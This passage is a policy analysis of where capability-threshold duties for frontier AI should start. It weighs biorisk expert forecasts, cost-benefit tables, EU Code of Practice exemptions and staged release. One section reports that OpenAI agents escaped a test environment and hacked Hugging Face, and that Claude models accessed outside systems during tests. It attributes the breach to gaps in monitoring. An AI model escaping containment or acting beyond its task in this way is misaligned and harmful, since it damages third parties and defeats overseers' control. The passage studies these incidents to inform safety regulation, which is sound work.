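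Amodei gives two main reasons for a law. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities were advancing too quickly for risk prevention to keep up. In November, he added that voluntary promises were not enough, because only a legal requirement could make every company comply. This second reason does not depend on Anthropic being unselfish. A company that takes expensive precautions has an interest in making its competitors take them too, and the public may benefit if the precautions are worthwhile.

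Amodei also answered the charge of regulatory capture in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. His examples include stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind them, and SB 53, which he said completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. That overstates the exemption. Smaller developers with models trained with more than 10^26 operations are exempt from the heaviest duties, but they still have to publish basic information and report incidents.

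Some of Amodei's proposals would clearly have drawbacks for Anthropic. One is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to help build the next. Challengers could use that time to catch up, particularly if the wait applied only to the most capable models. But slower progress at the frontier also lets existing models earn money for longer before better ones replace them, which most benefits the companies selling the best models.

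Amodei also rejects two protections that a company seeking regulatory capture would be expected to want. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the law, and wants states to be free in most areas to set stricter rules than the federal ones. The first position is hard to reconcile with capture. The second is less clear evidence against it, because a different rule in every state would multiply fixed costs, which small firms would find hardest to bear.

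Some supporters of stronger regulation also accuse Anthropic of putting its business first, but for the opposite reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the company's October draft was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Sacks thinks the draft would burden too many companies, while Hashim thinks it would restrain Anthropic too little. Both could be right, because a law that required a lot of paperwork but seldom blocked a release would be expensive for a start-up but little trouble for a large lab.

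Exempting every small firm would remove most of the advantage to large labs, but it would also exempt dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Critics who warn of regulatory capture therefore have to explain who would check such a model before its release. Supporters of wide coverage also need to show how a developer with $10 million in revenue could pay for the check and stay in business while waiting for it to finish.

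## How do these costs compare with the cost of missing a dangerous model?

Missing a dangerous model could cost tens of billions of dollars, so cheap duties such as reporting are worthwhile even for models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Withholding weights is justified only when the chance of danger is much higher, particularly if people can already download a similar model. The estimates of harm behind these conclusions are mostly expert judgements about biological attacks, because as far as anyone knows AI has not yet helped to cause an epidemic.

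### What experts expect a dangerous model to cost

The largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The panel then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain abilities.

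The institute later put a similar question to a second panel of 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. This question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the panel's answers before and after it learned the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

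| Panel and assumption | Median annual risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| **First panel (experts)** | |
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |
| **Second panel (everyone)** | |
| Before the trial results | 0.3% |
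| After the trial results | 0.2% |
| If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed | 0.7% |

Most of the first panel thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the 1.5% estimate were right, the second panel's starting estimate should have been close to it, but the median was 0.3%. The panels had different members, and some members of the second may not have known about o3's score. Still, the simplest explanation is that the virology test was a poorer sign of danger than the first panel thought. A red line based on that test alone would probably have been too low.

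The precautions in the table removed about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. They combined protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), a requirement that developers keep the weights of frontier models closed, and checks on people who order synthetic DNA. Because the experts judged these measures together, nobody can tell how much of the reduction comes from closed weights. If most of it comes from the DNA checks, keeping weights closed averts much less harm than the three measures do together.

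Before the trial results, the middle half of the second panel's estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 members who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had best predicted the trial, the estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The panel also thought that a fivefold rise in novices' laboratory success would only about double the risk of an outbreak, since an attacker also needs a motive, a plan and luck.

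In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the expected deaths from an AI capability. He sets a testable red line at the point where AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps to produce attack plans that experts consider satisfactory. He then estimates how many people could make such a virus, how many would try, how many would escape detection and how often an attack would start an epidemic. From these estimates, he calculates that crossing the line would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion.

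Six experts and five forecasters reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 2,000 expected deaths a year to 8,000. At the same value per death, the additional 6,000 deaths come to about $50 billion. The two studies are not independent, because Righetti also co-wrote the first survey and the same institute helped him with his own.

Both figures are for a year in which AI has crossed the capability threshold and nobody has taken further precautions. They exclude attacks by states and attacks with anthrax. Righetti's 90% range for such a year is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, and the reviewers' range is even wider.

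These figures are medians, but the stopping rule requires averages, which are higher when a few possible outcomes are extremely bad. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities like this, the average is four to six times the median. A supporter of wide margins could therefore argue that $50 billion is much too low. A sceptic could answer that the second panel's estimates fell after the trial, and that an average that depends so heavily on the worst few percent of outcomes is mostly guesswork.

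### Was the Hugging Face break-in a failure of a threshold?

The incidents of 2026 involved hacking, and most weren't failures of a threshold. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking requests so it could test them. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the METR investigation described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

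This would be under-inclusion if a model had tested below the trigger line and then reached a red line. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyberattack capability, the lower of the two levels in its policy. The upper level, "Critical", covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. It also covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems.

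In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026), several critics argued that the attack met this definition. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded that the phrase about severity leaves room for dispute. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still placed GPT-5.6 Sol at "High".

AISI has since produced some evidence for OpenAI's rating. In December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported attacks on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But the test did not include the unreleased model from the July attack, and that model may have crossed the threshold.

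OpenAI's own explanation is that it misjudged the model's capabilities and that some safeguards were missing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist said the escaped model was not monitored because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, likewise wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated its models' "real-world cyber capabilities". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also had some warning.

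A wider margin on monitoring might have stopped the attack. If OpenAI had begun monitoring every run at a level well below the one at which it expected trouble, it could have interrupted the agents sooner. A wider margin on releases would not have helped, because the attack came from inside a test.

Astra, the next model family, is a better case for caution. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's network in every completed run. These results suggest that OpenAI was right to be cautious. They don't show what an ordinary user can do with the released product, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

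| Event in 2026 | What went wrong | Could a wider margin have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI applied only some safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | Critics and OpenAI disagreed about which duties its "High" rating required | No; the model was already over that line |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face (July) | Weak containment, missing monitoring and agents that exceeded their task, after OpenAI underestimated them | Yes for monitoring, no for release |
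| Claude models got into outside systems during tests (disclosed in July) | Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, and the models went too far | Probably not |
| Astra may have reached "Critical" (August) | Nothing; OpenAI acted before it was sure | The precaution came in time |
| Anthropic's models may have crossed its AI research threshold (October) | Possibly a late warning | Perhaps |

The October case is the closest to pure under-inclusion, but it is still disputed. None of these events is a confirmed case of a developer releasing a model that tested as safe and then caused a catastrophe.

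### The costs side by side

Under the stopping rule, a duty should apply when a model's chance of being dangerous exceeds *C*/*A*, where *C* is the cost of the duty and *A* is the harm it averts if the model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model would do $50 billion of harm, about the figure from Righetti's reviewers. The costs and shares of harm averted in this table are invented.

| Duty | Cost (*C*) | Share of harm averted | Harm averted (*A*) | Worthwhile above | Best margin (points) |
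|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a regulator | $2 million | 1% | $500 million | 0.4% | 26.6 |
| Withhold weights, nothing similar public | $500 million | 50% | $25 billion | 2% | 22.4 |
| Withhold weights, similar model already public | $500 million | 5% | $2.5 billion | 20% | 13.9 |

The last column uses the elicitation gaps assumed earlier for open weights, with a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 7. Averting half the harm is plausible if the $50 billion is one year's harm and rivals need about six months to publish an equivalent model.

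A model with a 1% chance of being dangerous should be reported but not withheld. If the chance is 10%, withholding the model gains $2 billion on average when nothing similar is available. Once a rival publishes a similar model, withholding it loses $250 million on average, even though its capability hasn't changed. A regulator therefore needs to know what will happen to models that cross the threshold before choosing how wide the margin should be.

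After the July attack, OpenAI introduced monitoring that it estimates adds about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. If a developer monitors $100 million of computing and averts a tenth of the $50 billion loss, the duty costs $20 million and is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.4%, the same threshold as for reporting. Other parts of OpenAI's response cost more. It stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and in August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. If Astra had proved harmless, all of these costs would have counted as over-inclusion.

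The $500 million cost assumed for withholding weights is far above the earlier starting estimate of about $10 million in lost price savings because it also allows for losses to researchers, defenders and people who can't send their data elsewhere. Nobody has measured those losses, so someone who thinks they are small should favour a much wider margin than the table shows. If the cost were only $10 million, withholding would be worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.04%, or above 0.4% if a similar model is already public.

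The harm is just as uncertain. If a dangerous model did $5 billion of harm instead of $50 billion, the three bars would rise to 4%, 20% and 200%. A bar above 100% means no evidence about the model could justify withholding it. If the harm were $500 billion, the bars would fall to 0.04%, 0.2% and 2%. Even then, a model with a 1% chance of danger would not be worth withholding once people could download something similar.

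Other defences, such as having every DNA supplier check its customers, would also reduce the harm a dangerous model could do, so withholding it would avert less. By the first panel's estimates, the full set of precautions would leave only about a tenth of the added risk. Part of that reduction comes from closed weights, so a regulator can't divide *A* by ten when deciding whether to close them.

### Does catastrophic harm always justify a wide margin?

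Some catastrophes are so bad that almost any chance of them seems worth preventing. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is worthwhile in most of his model's scenarios, even with no weight given to future generations. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. By the values that US agencies put on preventing a death, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth more than a year's GDP per person.

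One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion, enough to pay for withholding 600 models a year at $500 million each. Kumar and Manning expect only about 15 models near the frontier. On Jones's figures, a rich country can easily afford a wide margin.

But Jones's estimate of how much to spend depends on how effectively the spending reduces risk. The last few points of a wide margin may barely reduce it, as in the first worked example. Even if a large safety budget is justified, the money might prevent more harm if spent on vaccines, secure laboratories or checks on DNA orders than on a wider margin.

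The comparison is also sensitive to tiny probabilities. At $10 million a life, the death of everyone in the United States would be a loss of about $3.4 quadrillion, so withholding a model at a cost of $500 million would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that outcome by one in seven million. Nobody can estimate the danger of an AI model nearly that precisely. The answer depends entirely on the far tail of the distribution of elicitation gaps, about which there is hardly any data.

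Small probabilities can be useful. Koessler and colleagues note that US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. Aircraft engineers can support this figure because they test the parts separately and have long records of how often each one fails. AI developers have no comparable record for the steps between a test score and a catastrophe.

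Anyone who counts a one-in-seven-million chance that releasing a model leads to disaster should also count equally remote chances that withholding it does harm. For example, the model might have helped someone develop a vaccine in the next pandemic. When both chances are guesses, we don't know which is larger, and multiplying their difference by an enormous loss doesn't tell us. The size of a possible catastrophe is a good reason to look for evidence about models far below the red line and to accept light duties there, but a much weaker reason to withhold every such model.

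The stopping rule also doesn't account for who bears each cost. Koessler and colleagues point out that limits based on total harms and benefits reflect a particular ethical view, and that regulators can adjust them for fairness. For instance, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. People who never use AI could reasonably object to even a small risk of death so that others can have cheaper software. That objection would justify a somewhat wider margin than one based only on total harms and benefits.

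### What waiting is worth

Nobody can undo the release of open weights. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, examines the economics of another irreversible choice, whether to build on land that nobody could restore. Keeping such a choice open has a value of its own if better information is coming.

Suppose an open-weight model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would be worth $500 million to users, but would cause $25 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. Waiting three months for a test would lose $100 million of the benefit, and the developer would then release the model unless the test found it dangerous.

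| Choice | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
| Publish now | $250 million |
| Never publish | $0 |
| Wait for a test that is always right | $396 million |
| Wait for a test that catches 73% of dangerous models | $310 million |
| Wait for a test that catches 36% of dangerous models | $219 million |
| Wait and learn nothing | $150 million |

The two imperfect tests also give a false alarm for 5% of harmless models. One detects dangerous models as often as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would detect a tripling of novices' odds of success, and the other as often as it would detect a doubling. On these figures, waiting for a trial of that size is worthwhile if a dangerous model triples the odds, but not if it only doubles them.

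With a perfect test, delaying release is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.4%, compared with 2% for withholding it permanently. The safety margin can therefore be wider when the models it catches wait only a short time for a good test, and should be narrower when the wait has no definite end. In practice, good tests are slow. If the result took nine months, as it did for Claude Opus 4, most of the $500 million could be lost before it arrived.

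Delaying a model can also cause irreversible losses. An AI model loses much of its value within months, so users can't recover the benefits they miss during a long delay. A start-up that runs out of money while waiting for test results won't reopen when its model passes. These losses are more certain than an epidemic, though much smaller.

Waiting is less valuable for hosted models, because the developer can still correct or withdraw them after release and can learn from their use. Delaying a hosted release therefore needs some other justification, such as a danger that would cause harm before anyone noticed it.

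Some people think governments should wait for evidence of harm before regulating AI. Casper and colleagues answer that waiting makes the evidence harder to get, because developers disclose little unless required to. A government can repeal a mistaken reporting rule, but nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights, so the value of keeping options open favours acting early on cheap duties that produce information. It gives less support to expensive restrictions, which may be hard to remove once in place. Koessler and colleagues list the danger of "locking in premature safety measures" among the reasons to define acceptable risk first.

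### Harms that open models help to prevent

If defenders needed a model, withholding it can also allow harm that open weights would have prevented. Call this harm *D*. Defenders lose this protection whether or not the model is dangerous, so *D* adds to *C*, and withholding is worthwhile only when the chance of danger exceeds (*C* + *D*)/*A*.

In the table, a *D* of $200 million would raise the threshold for withholding from 2% to 2.8%. The threshold would reach 20% only if the model prevented $4.5 billion of harm that defenders could not prevent in another way. A single model is unlikely to do that while other open models are available, but a rule that made every developer hold back might leave defenders unable to prevent that much harm.

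*D* is most likely to be large in cybersecurity, since attackers and defenders need similar skills. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model in July, and PromptArmor, a security company, quotes the lesson that other defenders should have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an incident. The model has to be good enough for the job but need not be the newest, so most defenders would still have a usable model if one frontier model were withheld.

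Much defensive work doesn't need open weights. Brockman describes how a hosted OpenAI product spent an hour repairing the security settings of his personal website. Defenders with ordinary weaknesses to fix can use such products, as long as the filters don't block them. Defenders who handle real attack code or confidential records bear the losses.

In biology, the first panel's precautions included requiring frontier models to stay closed, and the experts expected the precautions together to reduce the risk almost to its baseline. This suggests they did not expect open weights to prevent many epidemics, though nobody asked them about that separately. If they are right, the best margin for withholding weights is wider in biology than in cybersecurity, other things being equal.

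### Why the bills are easier to see

A developer knows what it paid for an audit, and an official can add up the hours spent on reports. The largest losses, whether from restricting safe models or missing dangerous ones, are much harder to observe. Nobody records the epidemic that a safeguard prevented, or the medical tool that somebody would have built with an unreleased model.

The benefit of precautions would be hard to observe. On the first panel's figures, if precautions reduced the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, the chance of no epidemic over ten years would rise from 88% to 96%. Most decades would have no epidemic with or without the precautions, and the only visible difference would be their cost. Critics could then conclude from ten years without an epidemic that the rules had been unnecessary.

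Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger as an example of misleading success. It had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and that record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Even if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, all nine would be safe 39% of the time. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that policy based only on existing evidence neglects harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before.

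Their argument applies equally to lost products, which they do not discuss. A drug company has to register most trials of a new medicine, so outsiders can sometimes see what it abandoned, but an AI developer can withhold a model without telling anyone it existed. The people who would have benefited don't know what they missed and can't complain to a regulator about it.

Regulators and developers have reasons to weigh the two errors differently. A regulator gets the blame if a model it cleared causes a disaster, but hardly any if a useful model never appears, so it has a reason to prefer wide margins. A developer pays the costs of wide margins but would bear little of the harm from a disaster, so it has a reason to prefer narrow ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk can tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. A regulator that made the estimates itself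 could be tempted to make them too high.

### How economists estimated both errors for new drugs

Drug regulators face the same choice, and economists have estimated the harm from erring in either direction. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines how strict the US Food and Drug Administration should be in judging clinical trials. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. A stricter standard lets fewer ineffective drugs through, but it also rejects more drugs that work or requires larger and slower trials.

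They estimated the harm from each mistake using national data on death and disability from each disease, and calculated the standard that would minimise the total expected harm from both mistakes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, that standard would allow a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of passing an ineffective drug, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it would allow 1.2% to 1.5%. By this measure, the usual standard was much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

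These percentages are error rates of a trial, so they can't be compared directly with *C*/*A*, but the same method can be used. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated separately for each disease whether regulators were too cautious, with both mistakes in the same units. Anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and repeat the calculation.

| What the method needs | New drugs | Capability margins |
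|---|---|---|
| How often the test is wrong | Statisticians can calculate it from the design of the trial | Known for a few trials, but not for most capability tests |
| Harm from a wrongful approval | Records of side effects | Expert estimates, with ranges of a hundredfold or more |
| Harm from a wrongful refusal | National data on death and disability | Rough estimates of lost savings, but none for research or defence |
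| Past decisions to learn from | Thousands of trials | A handful of precautionary decisions |

The comparison with drug approval makes AI look better than it should in one respect, because both errors in drug approval fall mainly on patients with the disease. A patient with pancreatic cancer may willingly take a drug that will probably fail, since the alternative is worse. With an AI model, the users get the benefit but strangers may suffer the harm, so the users' willingness to take a risk does much less to justify it. Doctors can also stop prescribing a drug that turns out to be dangerous.

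No published study appears to have estimated both the cost of over-inclusion and the cost of missing a dangerous model for a capability margin. Righetti converts a capability into expected deaths but leaves the decision about safeguards to others. The Future Society estimates some of the costs of over-inclusion, but for compute thresholds, and Nagle and Yue estimate others, but for open models as a whole. Jones weighs costs against benefits for a whole economy but doesn't address where a developer's duties should begin.

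Such a study would be easiest in biology. Righetti has defined a red line that a laboratory trial could test, and estimated the cost of crossing it. Researchers would still need to learn how often models that test some distance below that line actually reach it, and what biologists lose when a developer restricts a model that doesn't reach it. Answering the first question would take many more trials like Hong and colleagues', but researchers could start on the second by surveying the biologists whose requests the filters now block.

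## Can rules spare harmless models without narrowing the margin?

Without waiting for such a study, regulators can reduce the burden of over-inclusion by leaving the trigger line where it is and changing what happens to the models that cross it. They could require another test before imposing any expensive duty, or waive some duties for a model that is no more capable than one already on the market. They could also let a developer contest the classification or release the model in stages. All of these measures spare some harmless models, but they can also let a dangerous one through.

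### A second test before full duties

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measurement such as training compute should trigger light duties that a developer can later drop, while a more precise measurement can justify burdensome and lasting ones. They therefore treat a compute threshold as only an "initial filter". They note that the US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks first whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the ecological risk in detail only if it does.

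The same idea can work inside a capability margin. When a model crosses the trigger line, its developer must test it further, and the full duties apply only if those tests fail to clear it. This avoids a large burden when the full duties are filters or withheld weights, but it adds the risk that the further tests will clear a dangerous model.

How much that risk matters depends on how close the model scored to the red line. In the first worked example, elicitation gaps had a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5. Suppose full duties cost 1 unit per model and avert harm worth 100 units if the model is dangerous. A second test costs 0.05 units and flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. The table shows the average cost per model, including any harm that full duties would have averted.

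| Points below the red line | Chance of danger | No duties | Test first | Full duties at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 69% | 69 | 7.6 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 31% | 31 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 12.5 | 6.7% | 6.7 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 17.5 | 0.6% | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 22.5 | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1 |

Models close to the red line should come under full duties at once, because the second test would clear too many dangerous ones. Testing first is the best option for models 12.5 and 17.5 points from the line, and the most distant models aren't worth testing again. A rule with two lines, an inner one for full duties and an outer one for further testing, would put about 12 harmless models under full duties, compared with 19 under the best single margin. The expected number of missed dangerous models would rise only slightly, from 0.06 to 0.08.

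These results depend on a good second test. At 7.5 points, it would have to detect more than 98% of dangerous models to be worth running first. Hong and colleagues' trial would detect a tripling of novices' odds only 73% of the time. A test with that detection rate would still be useful at 17.5 points but not at 12.5. The second test also has to find what the first one missed. Repeating the same questions with the same tools would repeat the same errors, so the second test should use another method, such as retraining the model or running a trial with people.

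The EU Code partly adopts graded duties. Signatories run lighter tests during development, for example when training compute reaches a set amount or more users get access, and must test more thoroughly if the results warrant it. But every covered model needs a full assessment before release. The European Commission's text lets developers use less advanced methods only where these can "conclusively" rule out a risk, which is hard to do when nobody knows how large the elicitation gap is.

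### Comparison with a model already judged safe

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the work required for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the developer can show that the large model is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has little left to do for them.

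The comparison starts from a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- It reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office has received the report.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

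The developer must then show that the new model is at least about as safe as the reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on any of the relevant quick benchmarks, although the developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, the developer must not know of any difference, such as in design or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model can qualify for biological risk but not for cyberattacks.

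If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't need outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give them free access afterwards. The developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Future Society puts the cost of outside evaluations for a model trained with 10^26 operations at about €410,000, or 29% of the total for the basic duties.

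The exemption does much less to reduce the costs the margin adds. If the reference model is safe only because of its filters, the new model needs similar filters. For the same reason, a developer could hardly justify publishing a model's weights by comparing that model with a hosted one that has filters.

Uncertainty also makes the exemption harder to get. The developer must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and for what it doesn't know about the reference. Suppose each model's benchmark score has a standard error of 2 points. To be 95% sure that the new model is no more capable, the developer would need it to score about 4.7 points below the reference. A model exactly as capable as the reference would score that low only 5% of the time. Halving both standard errors would reduce the required difference to about 2.3 points.

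Newcomers also have trouble because they need a reference model. Under the Code, developers are assumed to know their own models well enough, but to know somebody else's well enough only if they have all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights. A newcomer therefore depends on what others publish.

Meta and DeepSeek have not signed the Code, so their recent open models may never have gone through its full assessment. Their models from before July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment, but at METR's latest pace the frontier has advanced by almost five doublings since then, so few competitive new models would score as low. If wide margins lead developers to keep more weights private, newcomers will have even fewer references to choose from.

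The exemption also carries the risk that the reference model was never safe. If people find a much better way to draw out its capabilities, the same method may work on every model that relied on it. The developers of those models then have six months to find another reference or complete the work they skipped, which may be too late for a model whose weights are already public.

### Security for models weaker than an open one

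The Code applies a simpler comparison to security. It doesn't require a developer to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index, so a frontier model could qualify for this exemption within months of its release.

A large developer saves little from this exemption, because it still has to protect its newer models and usually keeps them on the same systems. The exemption is worth more to a small firm whose only model is behind the best open ones. But if other developers withhold their weights, the small firm may have to pay for security it would otherwise have avoided.

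This exemption compares capabilities in general, which is a weakness because a model could be worse than an open rival at most things but much better at biology. The Code doesn't specify whether the developer of such a model would still have to protect it. Comparing the two models separately for each risk, as Appendix 2 does, would close this gap but would require more testing.

### Contesting the classification

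A developer can also argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. If it succeeds, it would be exempt from all the duties described above, including those that apply regardless of the margin. The procedure is therefore most useful for models that crossed the compute threshold without being especially capable.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass the threshold. The developer can include arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to do this.

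A developer can make two arguments. The first is that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. The Commission treats this as a moving standard, so the argument gets easier to make as the most advanced models improve. The video generators on Epoch AI's list of large models might qualify. The second is that the model poses no systemic risk even though it is among the most advanced. For this argument, the developer can't rely on its safeguards. That could rule out the argument for a developer who filtered weapons-related material out of the training data, because the Code lists data filtering as a safeguard.

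The developer has to provide the evidence, often early. Developers plan their computing before training begins, so they may have to notify the Commission before there is a model to test. They can submit forecasts of benchmark results, but these are weaker evidence than tests of a finished model. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its decision. The developer of a harmless model could therefore pay for much of the work before learning that it was unnecessary.

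These conditions keep the risk of a mistaken exemption low. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk on its own initiative. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again every six months if the Commission refuses. Article 52 doesn't give this right to developers whose models were classified by compute. Models classified this way are more likely to need reassessment because compute is the cruder measure.

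It is unclear whether any developer's challenge has succeeded. No challenge, accepted or rejected, appears to have become public by early December 2026. Developers submit their arguments through a confidential platform, described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to the Commission, the AI Office has also held technical discussions with developers about compliance since 2025. It may have settled some doubtful cases in those discussions. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it would not identify developers whose challenges had succeeded.

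The procedure will matter more as more models pass the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Campos notes that chairs of the Code's drafting groups have suggested raising the threshold to 10^26 operations. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that would reduce the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. Raising the threshold would be far quicker than deciding 53 separate challenges, but it would spare those models regardless of what they can do.

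### Staged release and holds that expire

Staged release lets people use a model before its developer knows everything about it. The Code's examples include starting with vetted users, adding others as monitoring results come in, and withholding the weights at first. Most users lose little while a model is available only as a hosted service, and the developer learns from their use of it. CADE reports that at the July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office explained how data on real use can contribute to risk assessments.

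This evidence is more useful for a hosted release than for an open one. Monitoring shows what people do with the filters in place, but not what somebody could do after retraining the model. Six months without serious misuse would therefore be weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish.

The early stages of a release carry their own risks. GovAI finds that biological evaluations have focused on ordinary public release and covered trusted access programmes less consistently. A developer could evaluate the public version carefully and still give the first users a more dangerous one.

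A hold with no end date can become a permanent refusal without anyone deciding to refuse. A review date prevents this, but the rule also has to specify what happens if the evidence is still unclear by then. Releasing the model by default could let out a dangerous one, while extending the hold could bankrupt a start-up. Deadlines for government testing raise the same problem.

The better default depends on whether the developer can undo the release. A developer could release a hosted model on the review date unless testers had found a danger, but keep weights private until a specified test was complete. British MPs have also singled out open weights in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which includes "stronger safeguards for irreversible release" in its chapter on gaps in regulation.

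Reviews also have to come soon enough. Under EU rules, a designated model can't be reassessed for at least six months, but open models typically trail the frontier by four months, so a harmless model would often have an open rival before its first review. A review every two or three months would be more useful, and another could follow whenever somebody publishes a similar model.

### Who pays for better tests?

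Better tests shrink the uncertainty that the margin covers. In the first worked example, halving the standard deviation of the gaps spared 9.3 harmless models on average. If restricting a harmless model costs users $10 million, the improvement is worth about $93 million, or nearly $2 million for each of the 50 models tested. This per-model figure is higher than The Future Society's estimate of the cost of all the evaluations of a model at 10^26 operations.

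The Code makes the developer pay for testing. It must give its testers enough time, staff, computing power and engineering support, and provide outside evaluators with adequate resources. But much of the benefit of a new test goes to others. Rivals can copy the method once it is public, and the test may show that the developer's own model is dangerous. Developers therefore have reason to spend less on testing methods than society would want, which is an argument for public funding.

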